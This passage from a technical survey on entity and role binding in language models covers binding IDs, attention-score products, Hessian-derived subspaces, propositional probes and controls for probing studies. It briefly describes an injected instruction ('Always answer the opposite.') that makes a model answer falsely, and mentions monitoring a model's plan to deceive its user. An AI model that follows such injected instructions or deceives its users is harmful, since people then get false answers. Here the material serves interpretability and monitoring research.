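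This cancellation also explains why an additive score can't match tokens. If the score were g(x) + h(y), the softmax would cancel g(x), and the head would attend to the same tokens for a question about Alice as for one about Bob.

### Two features on each side

Suppose that the activation at the end of the question has two features: "asks for a country", with strength 1, and a tag for the person, which is −1 for Alice and 1 for Bob. Each token in the text also has two features: "is a country", which is 0 or 1, and the same tag. Let the two country features have an interaction of 3, the two tags an interaction of 2, and the other two pairs an interaction of 0. The scores are then

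```
             is a country    tag    asking about Bob    asking about Alice
Alice             0          −1           −2                     2
France            1          −1            1                     5
Bob               0           1            2                    −2
Thailand          1           1            5                     1
```

When the question is about Bob, the softmax gives Thailand 94% of the attention. Both products are necessary, because France and Thailand would tie with only the country product, and Bob and Thailand would tie with only the tag product. A sparse autoencoder with nonnegative latents would need a separate latent for each tag, but the calculation would otherwise be similar.

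### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of such tags, which they call binding IDs. They gave LLaMA-30B short texts that place two people in the capital cities of two countries, then asked which city one of them lives in. Their hypothesis is that the model adds one vector for the word and another for the pair it belongs to:

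```
k-th name:       f(name) + b(k)
k-th country:    g(country) + c(k)
```

The vectors b(k) and c(k) need not be equal, as long as later layers can recognise that they belong together.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated b(1) − b(0) by subtracting the average activation of the first name from that of the second over 500 samples, so that differences between individual names average out. Adding this vector to the first name and subtracting it from the second should exchange their IDs without changing the names. They did the same for the countries. Accuracy in the table refers to the original text, so a score of 0 means that the model always preferred the other person's city:

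| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, with accuracies between 0.97 and 1.00.

The last row matters most for the question of products. Applying the four-run formula from the previous section to the first column gives 0.97 − 0.00 − 0.00 + 0.99 = 1.96, out of a maximum of 2. Each exchange reverses the answer when made alone and restores it when the other has already been made, so neither has a fixed effect of its own. The product of two tags, each 1 or −1, behaves the same way.

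The experiment shows that the answer depends on whether the IDs match, but it doesn't show which part of the model compares them. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads make the comparison, using the attention score as a measure of similarity. Their other results fit this idea. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they gave two pairs IDs that were close together, but IDs that were far apart worked well, even if they were new linear combinations of the originals.

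The IDs also carry over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, the researchers replaced the IDs with other vectors. Accuracy was 88% with IDs estimated from the same task, 80% with IDs from a task about favourite foods, 71% with IDs from a task about coloured shapes, and 31% with random vectors, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

They found one exception in a multiple-choice task with another model, Tulu-13B. They copied the activations at the end of the word "Negative" and at the following space from a prompt with the answer labels exchanged. The text at these two tokens was the same in both prompts, yet copying the activations almost completely changed the answer, so they must have contained the option together with its label. An analyst would have to look for this kind of binding within a token, using the methods of earlier sections.

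### An additive code with a multiplicative check

If binding IDs are additive, an ordinary dictionary can describe each token with one atom for "Thailand" and another for "second pair". A product term in the decoder would not improve this description. The product arises only when the model compares two tokens, so someone who studies one activation at a time could correctly find an additive code and still miss how the model uses it.

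This additive code works because each token contains only one filler. It would not be enough for an activation that summarises a whole sentence, such as the full-stop activations that Zhang and McCoy studied.

Attention can also perform the unbinding calculation from the background section. Suppose the token "doctor" carries the filler (2, 1) and the agent role (1, 0), and "nurse" carries the filler (1, 3) and the patient role (1, 1). Let a head use the roles as keys, the fillers as the vectors it adds up, and the unbinding vector (1, −1) as its query. The scores are 1 for "doctor" and 0 for "nurse", so without the softmax the output is

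```
1·(2, 1) + 0·(1, 3) = (2, 1) = doctor
```

This is the product S₁u from the background section, but the model doesn't need to store the matrix S₁. A softmax would turn scores of 1 and 0 into weights of 73% and 27%, so a real head needs larger differences between scores to isolate one filler.

Binding IDs alone could not replace the roles in the example. An ID shows that two tokens belong together, but not how. This is enough in Feng and Steinhardt's texts, because each pair is a person and a place. But in "the doctor treated the nurse", both nouns belong to the same event, so a shared ID would not show who treated whom.

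### Finding the binding subspace with a Hessian

To read pairings from activations without querying the model, an analyst needs to know which directions carry the IDs. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) finds these directions with a Hessian. This Hessian links the activations at two tokens through the rest of the model, unlike the Hessians between latents within one layer.

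They start from texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore. Therefore, John lives in". First they move the IDs of the two names to their midpoint, and do the same for the countries, so that the model can no longer match names to countries. Then, in every layer, they add a vector x to the activation of one name and a vector y to the activation of one country. They define F(x, y) as the probability of the correct country, averaged over questions about both names and over 20 texts. The Hessian H contains the mixed second derivatives of F, with one row for each entry of x and one column for each entry of y.

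First derivatives would show little here. If only a name's ID moves, the two countries still match it equally well. If only a country's ID moves, that country becomes a better or worse match for both names, which should raise the probability of the correct answer to one question and lower it for the other. The average changes only when x and y move together in directions that the model compares, and H measures this joint effect.

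The model, Tulu-2-13B, has activations with 5,120 entries, so H is a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix. Feng and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition, H = USVᵀ, and keep the 50 most important directions. The similarity of two tokens with activations p and q at layer 15 is then

```
similarity(p, q) = pᵀ U S² Uᵀ q
```

where U and S now contain only those 50 directions. Like an attention score, this is a bilinear form in two activations, but it is symmetric by construction. It can therefore group tokens but cannot represent a relation that has a direction.

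As a check, they took texts with three people and swapped the part of two names' activations that lies in this subspace. This swapped the pairings of any two of the three people, although H came from texts with only two. Swapping in random subspaces of any size did not work. Swapping in a subspace found by gradient descent on two-person texts worked for the first two people but not for the second and third.

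### Reading facts from the subspace

Feng and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise names, countries, foods and occupations at single tokens. Their method, a propositional probe, assigns each recognised country, food or occupation to the most similar name. Each test text gives three facts about each of two people. The table compares this method with prompting the model directly. "All correct" is the share of texts for which the predicted facts are exactly the six true ones. "Overlap" is the number of facts that the predicted and true sets share, divided by the number of distinct facts across both sets.

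| Test texts | All correct: probes | All correct: asking | Overlap: probes | Overlap: asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| English stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The practical reason to use the method is that the probes still recovered the facts when an injected instruction made the model answer wrongly (last row).

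The suitable baseline for overlap scores is 0.33, the value to expect from a method that has no information about binding. Feng and colleagues write that random guessing would score near zero, but this refers to guessing the words as well as the pairings. A method that identifies every word but assigns all six facts to one person gets three right and three wrong, for an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33. Replacing the Hessian's subspace with a random one gave exactly this score on the templates.

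Most of the decline on stories seems to come from errors in recognising words. The four word probes found the correct set of words in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of the English stories. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of stories, so accuracy could not have been much higher than that even with perfect binding. For Spanish, the figure is 35%.

The binding subspace has weaknesses too. After introducing Alice and Bob, some texts continued "The latter lives in Germany. The former lives in France." The probes got both facts right in only 44% of these texts. Independent guesses would give 25%, and pairing names and countries by their order would give 0%, so the subspace seems to reflect both the true pairings and the order. In 78% of the failures, the method assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring a different person for each country raised accuracy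 to 76%, but guessing would then give 50%. With three people, the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second from the third, even though swapping their IDs worked. Feng and colleagues suggest that some of the 50 dimensions may be unrelated to binding.

In another test, the texts stated the genders of people in stereotypically male or female occupations. Both methods lost accuracy when the text contradicted the stereotype, but the probes lost much less. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) later used the same setup and reports accuracies of 95% when the text matched the stereotype and 94% when it contradicted it, higher than the Hessian method's averages. It predicts the index of the bound person using only the activation at the gender word. If IDs can be read from single tokens in this way, an analyst can decode each token's ID separately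 and compare the IDs, without fitting a bilinear form.

### Attributing a score to pairs of features

The Hessian identifies a subspace, but not which heads use it or which features lie in it. Expanding the attention score into products of latents can identify both. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) did this for OthelloGPT, and *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) did it for Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

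Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each layer. They computed how much each attention head contributed to an important connection between a feature at one token and a feature at another. For the heads that mattered, they then listed the products in the attention score by size.

One prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two interactions contributed to the attention from the last word to "Sue". The "Mary" feature at the query interacted with the "token after Mary" feature at the key, and the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature interacted with itself. The cross terms between these two interactions were weak, as in the worked example above. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally"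 and instead predicted generic names for aunts.

The clearest case of matching concerns the question of whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads whose interactions had opposite signs:

```
                       yellow × banana     red × banana
concordance heads             +                  −
discordance heads             −                  +
```

Weakening "yellow" and adding "red" on the query side of these heads moved attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". This is good causal evidence for a product, because the effect of the colour depends on what it is compared with.

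The interaction between "yellow" and "banana" can be part of M because the model learned in training that bananas are yellow. But M can't contain a fact that is specific to one text, such as that Bob lives in Thailand. For that, the model needs something like an ID that it can attach to any name and any country. Kamath and colleagues name entity binding as a future application of their method, but they don't test it in any of their examples.

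### Ranking the products

If 64 latents are active at each token, one score contains 4,096 products of latents, and the largest are not always the most informative. In the worked example, the country product contributes 3 to Thailand's score and the tag product contributes only 2. But the country product also contributes 3 to France's score, so the difference of 4 between the two scores comes entirely from the tags. To explain why a head attends more to one token than another, an analyst should therefore expand the difference between their scores. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not automatically find such competition between tokens.

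Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make M depend on the distance between the tokens, and normalise activations before computing the score. The expansion then has to use the M for that distance and a linear approximation of the normalisation. The error terms may matter more for binding. If the dictionary has no atoms for IDs, the product of the two tokens' IDs falls in the error terms, those with e and e′, and the list of feature pairs will not show why the head attended to the correct token.

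*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits W_Q and W_K into rank-one parts instead of using a dictionary of activation features. Each part responds to one direction of the activation, and the attention score is a sum of products, one for each pair of a query part and a key part.

### Testing the match inside the head

Feng and Steinhardt exchanged IDs in the activations, which doesn't show where the model compares them. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes a more direct test, for heads that help select which box or object the model retrieves. It estimates ID directions by averaging the heads' query and key vectors over 100 prompts with random words, then changes the ID in the query, in the keys, or in both. If the attention score multiplies the IDs, changing only the query should redirect attention to another pair, and changing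 the keys to match should return it to the original pair. Changing both repeats the double exchange from the binding-ID experiment, but on the queries and keys, which are the two factors of the attention score.

A head may also use several products for the same match. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compares how queries and keys vary together when the key belongs to the correct box and when it does not. It finds one subspace for the order of the pairs and another for the identity of the queried word. Changing the keys in both subspaces moved attention further than changing them in either one alone, which is consistent with each subspace contributing its own product to the score.

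*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports a similar combination in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Retrieval by position worked well for pairs near the beginning or end of the text but became unreliable in the middle, where the models also relied on the queried word and on a direct pointer to the answer. An experiment with only two pairs has no middle, so it can make position look sufficient. Removing one product may also leave the answer unchanged because another still identifies the right token. An analyst would need to remove the products together before concluding that the head does not use them.

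## Checking that a recovered structure is binding

A probe that separates "the doctor treated the nurse" from "the nurse treated the doctor" may only be detecting which noun comes first. Six checks can rule out explanations like this. The first two concern the choice of sentences and are easy to apply, while the last requires intervening on the model.

### The same words in different roles

The first check is to test on role-swapped minimal pairs, because otherwise a probe can guess roles from the meanings of the words. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained probes to tell whether a noun is the subject or the object of its sentence. The probes were accurate from the first layer of the language model BERT when nouns had typical roles, as in "the chef chopped the onion", but only in later layers when the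 roles were untypical. Typical sentences dominate ordinary text, so an average over all sentences hides this difference. In the later layers, the probes also worked on swapped sentences such as "the onion chopped the chef", so those layers represent more than each word's usual role.

The second check is to balance word order and grammatical construction. In simple active sentences the agent comes first, so a probe for "doctor as agent" may only detect that "doctor" comes first. Construction also strongly affects activations. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared sentence representations in four language models. In all four, "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to "the author saved the lawyer" than to "the author was saved by the lawyer". People who rated such sentences judged the active and passive versions of the same event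 to be more similar.

Denning and colleagues point out that even with both active and passive sentences, a classifier can use a shortcut that combines the order of the nouns with the presence of "by". They therefore wrote each event in 12 constructions, including "it was the woman who the milk was given to by the man", and tested on two constructions left out of training. Their linear classifiers judged whether two sentences assigned the same roles. On the models' activations, accuracy was mostly below 60%. In the best layer, it ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions they left out. Using one attention head in BERT, accuracy was 79%.

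The low scores are weak evidence that the activations don't encode roles, because the classifiers received the difference between two activations. Suppose the activations have the value 1 along some direction for one role assignment and −1 for the other. The difference is then 0 when the assignments match and 2 or −2 when they are opposite. A linear classifier can't separate 0 from both 2 and −2, so it can succeed only if the order of subtraction makes the sign predictable. Zhang and McCoy's probes avoided this problem by predicting the subject and object directly.

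### An additive baseline and new combinations

The third check is an additive baseline with the same number of parameters, which shows whether an improvement comes from products or from extra flexibility. With 16 features, a linear probe has 16 weights, while a quadratic probe has 152: 16 for single features, 16 for squares and 120 for products of two different features. A fairer baseline would use nine or ten functions of each feature separately, such as indicators for different ranges of its strength. If this baseline does as well as the quadratic probe, the features have nonlinear effects but need not interact. The analyst must fix the features in advance, because rotating the coordinates can turn a product into a difference of squares, which the baseline can represent.

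The baseline for a tensor product encoder assigns an unrelated direction to each role–filler pair. This baseline fits as well as the encoder unless the filler or role vectors have too few dimensions to be linearly independent.

An additive model of how objects combine can also fit well and still miss a multiplicative interaction between the features of each object. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied CLIP, which represents each image or caption as a single vector. Adding one vector per object captured 92% of the variance for captions of two-object scenes, but this does not show how the vector for "red cube" depends on "red" and "cube". A simple neural network could not capture that dependence in CLIP, and Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP effectively memorises objects. In transformers they trained from scratch on enough combinations,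 colour and shape interacted multiplicatively, and the models could recognise new objects.

The fourth check is therefore to test the probe on role–filler combinations held out of its training, which shows whether it has memorised a list. The analyst should match the withheld data to the claim, because a probe can pass one such test and fail another. Withholding "professor as subject" tests whether knowledge of a word transfers between roles. Withholding every sentence about a pair of nouns tests whether one role direction works for other nouns. Withholding a construction tests whether the result depends on grammar.

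### Random subspaces and changed partners

The fifth check is to compare the subspace claimed to carry binding with random subspaces of the same rank. A random projection to 16 dimensions retains a little information about almost everything in the activation, so accuracy above chance doesn't show that the chosen subspace is special. When the experiment removes a subspace, the random control should not only have the same rank but also change the activation by a similar amount.

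The sixth check is an intervention that should change who is paired with which role. Adding a supposed "doctor as agent" direction may simply make the model more likely to say "doctor". Asking two questions after the same edit distinguishes these effects:

```
                      who treated someone?     who was treated?
role direction        "doctor" more likely     "doctor" less likely
word direction        "doctor" more likely     "doctor" more likely
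```

Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of binding IDs is the right kind of test, because it reversed the answers about both people. In a related experiment, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the vector for one object from a CLIP embedding and added the vector for an object that differed in one property, such as colour. Edited caption embeddings retrieved the intended scene up to 99% of the time. But this edit also changes which colours are present. Exchanging the two objects' colours would be a stricter test, because it would keep the same concepts.

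### When the probe does the multiplying

A quadratic probe needs extra care because it can compute a product that the network never computes. In the earlier example for quadratic latents, x₁ stood for noun order, x₂ for active or passive voice, and x₁x₂ gave the agent. If an activation contains x₁ and x₂ but the network never combines them, a quadratic probe would still identify the agent every time, whereas a linear probe could get at most three of the four combinations right. Balancing order and voice does not solve this problem, because the agent is still exactly their product in a balanced set.

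Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label that stayed the same in all contexts. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
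|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical links between words, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links between words, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The two probes label parts of speech with almost equal accuracy, but the one with a hidden layer is much better at memorising. That probe also tended to label "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them itself. Selectivity also depends on how a probe is trained. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7.

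Giving words random labels tests whether a probe can memorise, rather than whether features combine multiplicatively, so a control for binding needs different labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to build a control around a suspected shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position.

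To check a probe for roles, an analyst could give each combination of construction and noun order a random label. If a quadratic probe learns these labels as easily as the real roles, its accuracy on the roles shows only that construction and order are readable from the activation.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have learned the task by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the best model for Hewitt and Liang's control task is one that purely memorises, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure also accounts for the effort of learning the probe.

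### A worked example with three language models

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these checks to the workspace lens, a recent method for reading a model's internal state. The lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), assigns each vocabulary token the direction that, on average over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The workspace part of an activation is a sum of a few of these directions, with nonnegative weights, that approximates the activation.

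The lens works like an additive dictionary whose atoms are already named. Gurnee and colleagues note that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the concepts are bound. Dawlah and colleagues point out that this limitation matters for safety monitoring, because a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model.

Dawlah and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT on three noun pairs: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. They used four constructions (active or passive, cleft, relative clause and dative). The 2,400 sentences came in families of four, each with a target noun in both roles and both positions.

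They trained linear probes on the full activation, its workspace part, the remainder, and a random subspace of matched rank. The table gives accuracies in the order the models appear above; chance is 0.5. In the first column, the probes were trained on the same noun pair and read the last token of the sentence. In the second, the noun pair was new and the probes read the target noun's token.

| Decoded from | Known pair, last token | New pair, target noun |
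|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.989, 0.975, 0.978 | 0.594, 0.644, 0.601 |
| Remainder | 0.984, 0.949, 0.974 | 0.626, 0.603, 0.605 |
| Random subspace | 0.643, 0.589, 0.590 | 0.713, 0.613, 0.575 |
| Workspace | 0.587, 0.573, 0.574 | 0.524, 0.514, 0.510 |

The first column shows that a linear probe can recover the pairing almost perfectly from the full activation, without using any products. The workspace part loses nearly all of this information and does no better than a random subspace. An analyst who looked only at the workspace could wrongly conclude that the model does not represent who did what.

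The gap between the workspace and the random subspace is clear on Qwen, but only 0.016 on the two Gemma models. In another test on Gemma-3-12B, the random subspace's accuracy varied by 0.017 between random seeds, so it is safer to say that the workspace does no better than random on Gemma than to say it does worse. The ranks also match only approximately, because the lens chooses up to 16 directions separately for each activation, while the random subspace stays the same for all sentences.

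The near-ceiling accuracy also depends on training the probe on the noun pair. When the researchers held out a pair at the last token, accuracy on the full activation fell to 0.283, well below chance, so some property that predicted the role in the training pairs predicted the opposite role in the new one. They attribute the reversal to the probing setup, since it occurred for every part of the activation. At the target noun, the probes transferred to new pairs only weakly. On Qwen, the random subspace scored higher than the full activation, which contains at least as much information, so these scores partly reflect how well each probe generalises. The study is strong evidence that role assignments for familiar nouns are linearly readable, but much weaker evidence that all nouns share one role direction.

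To check whether linear probes were too weak for the workspace, Dawlah and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe and a probe on random nonlinear features. At the target noun, the quadratic probe scored 0.522 on Qwen's workspace and 0.449 on Gemma-3-12B's, and the random subspace did better with every type of probe. Because a quadratic probe can multiply features, its failure is more informative than a linear probe's. However, judging by their scores, these extra checks seem to have used new noun pairs, which makes them weaker evidence about the first column.

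### Steering and the binding score

The next experiment added a role direction to the activation and then asked a question such as "Who treated someone?". The researchers measured the log-odds of the target noun against the other noun, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Without any edit, one family with "doctor" as the target gave

```
the doctor treated the lawyer              8.75
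the lawyer was treated by the doctor       8.37
the doctor was treated by the lawyer      −1.00
the lawyer treated the doctor             −2.38
```

The average is 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. The researchers push towards "agent" and, separately, towards "patient", and the binding score is the average amount by which the two pushes shrink this gap. For example, the score is 3 if the push towards "agent" raises only the two patient sentences by 3 and the push towards "patient" lowers only the two agent sentences by 3. The score is 0 if each push shifts all four sentences equally.

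On Gemma-3-12B, pushing towards "agent" and "patient" changed the log-odds by +0.94 and −0.99, while a random direction changed them by −0.01. But on all three models, the binding scores stayed within the range that control directions produced. One of these controls was the direction of a noun absent from the sentence:

| Model | Role direction | Direction of an absent noun |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | −0.0006 | −0.0046 |
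| Gemma-3-12B | −0.0140 | −0.0308 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | −0.1809 | −0.2161 |

Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the directions change the model's answers about roles without affecting binding more than the controls do. This result is less informative than the probing, for two reasons. First, a real role direction would also score 0 if its effect were additive in the log-odds, because every sentence would shift equally. Second, they found the direction by averaging the gradient that favours the target noun over the other noun, across sentences with the target in either role. This tends to find a direction that makes the model more likely to answer "doctor", whatever the doctor's role. Asking "who was treated?" after the same intervention would have distinguished a role direction from one that only favours "doctor".

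The researchers also acknowledge that a check of the editing method failed. Swapping the lens components of two nouns should have raised the other noun's probability by at least 0.05, but the largest change was 0.0048, so the edits may have been too weak. They suggest copying in the activation from the sentence with reversed roles as a better positive control.

### Removing the workspace

The last experiment removed the ten most active lens directions and compared two tasks, naming the agent and recalling which participant matched a professional cue. The "extra loss" below is the proportional drop in the log-odds margin on the role task minus the drop on the recall task. The results are for edits at the target noun:

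| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Extra loss, workspace | Extra loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Gemma-3-27B-IT is the exception to the generally negative results. Removing the workspace directions damaged its role answers far more than removing random ones, and the effect was similar with three versions of the lens. At the last token, the extra loss was −0.001. The model is larger than Gemma-3-12B and is also the only instruction-tuned model in the study, so we can't tell which difference matters. The damage also doesn't show that these directions encode the role, since the model may instead use them to identify the noun it assigns a role to.

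Of the other two models, Qwen gives the more convincing negative result, because the workspace edit changed the activation about five times as much as the random edit did, yet caused almost no extra damage. Gemma-3-12B had a large extra loss, but this is hard to interpret because the two tasks differed too much in difficulty to meet the study's own condition for a fair comparison.

Dawlah and colleagues caution that they tested only dense transformers, English sentences about agents and patients, and mainly one layer per model. Their results still show why a study needs several controls:

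| Check | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Role-swapped minimal pairs | The activation represents roles, when the probe relies on which nouns are usually agents |
| Balanced word order and construction | The probe reads the agent, when it reads the first noun or the passive voice |
| Additive baseline with equal parameters | Products explain the improvement, when extra flexibility does |
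| Held-out role–filler combinations | Different fillers share a role direction, when the method has memorised each pair |
| Control task for a quadratic probe | The network combines two features, when the probe combines them |
| Rank-matched random subspace | The chosen subspace is special, when any subspace of that size works as well |
| Intervention that changes the partner | The edit changes who fills the role, when it only makes one word more likely |
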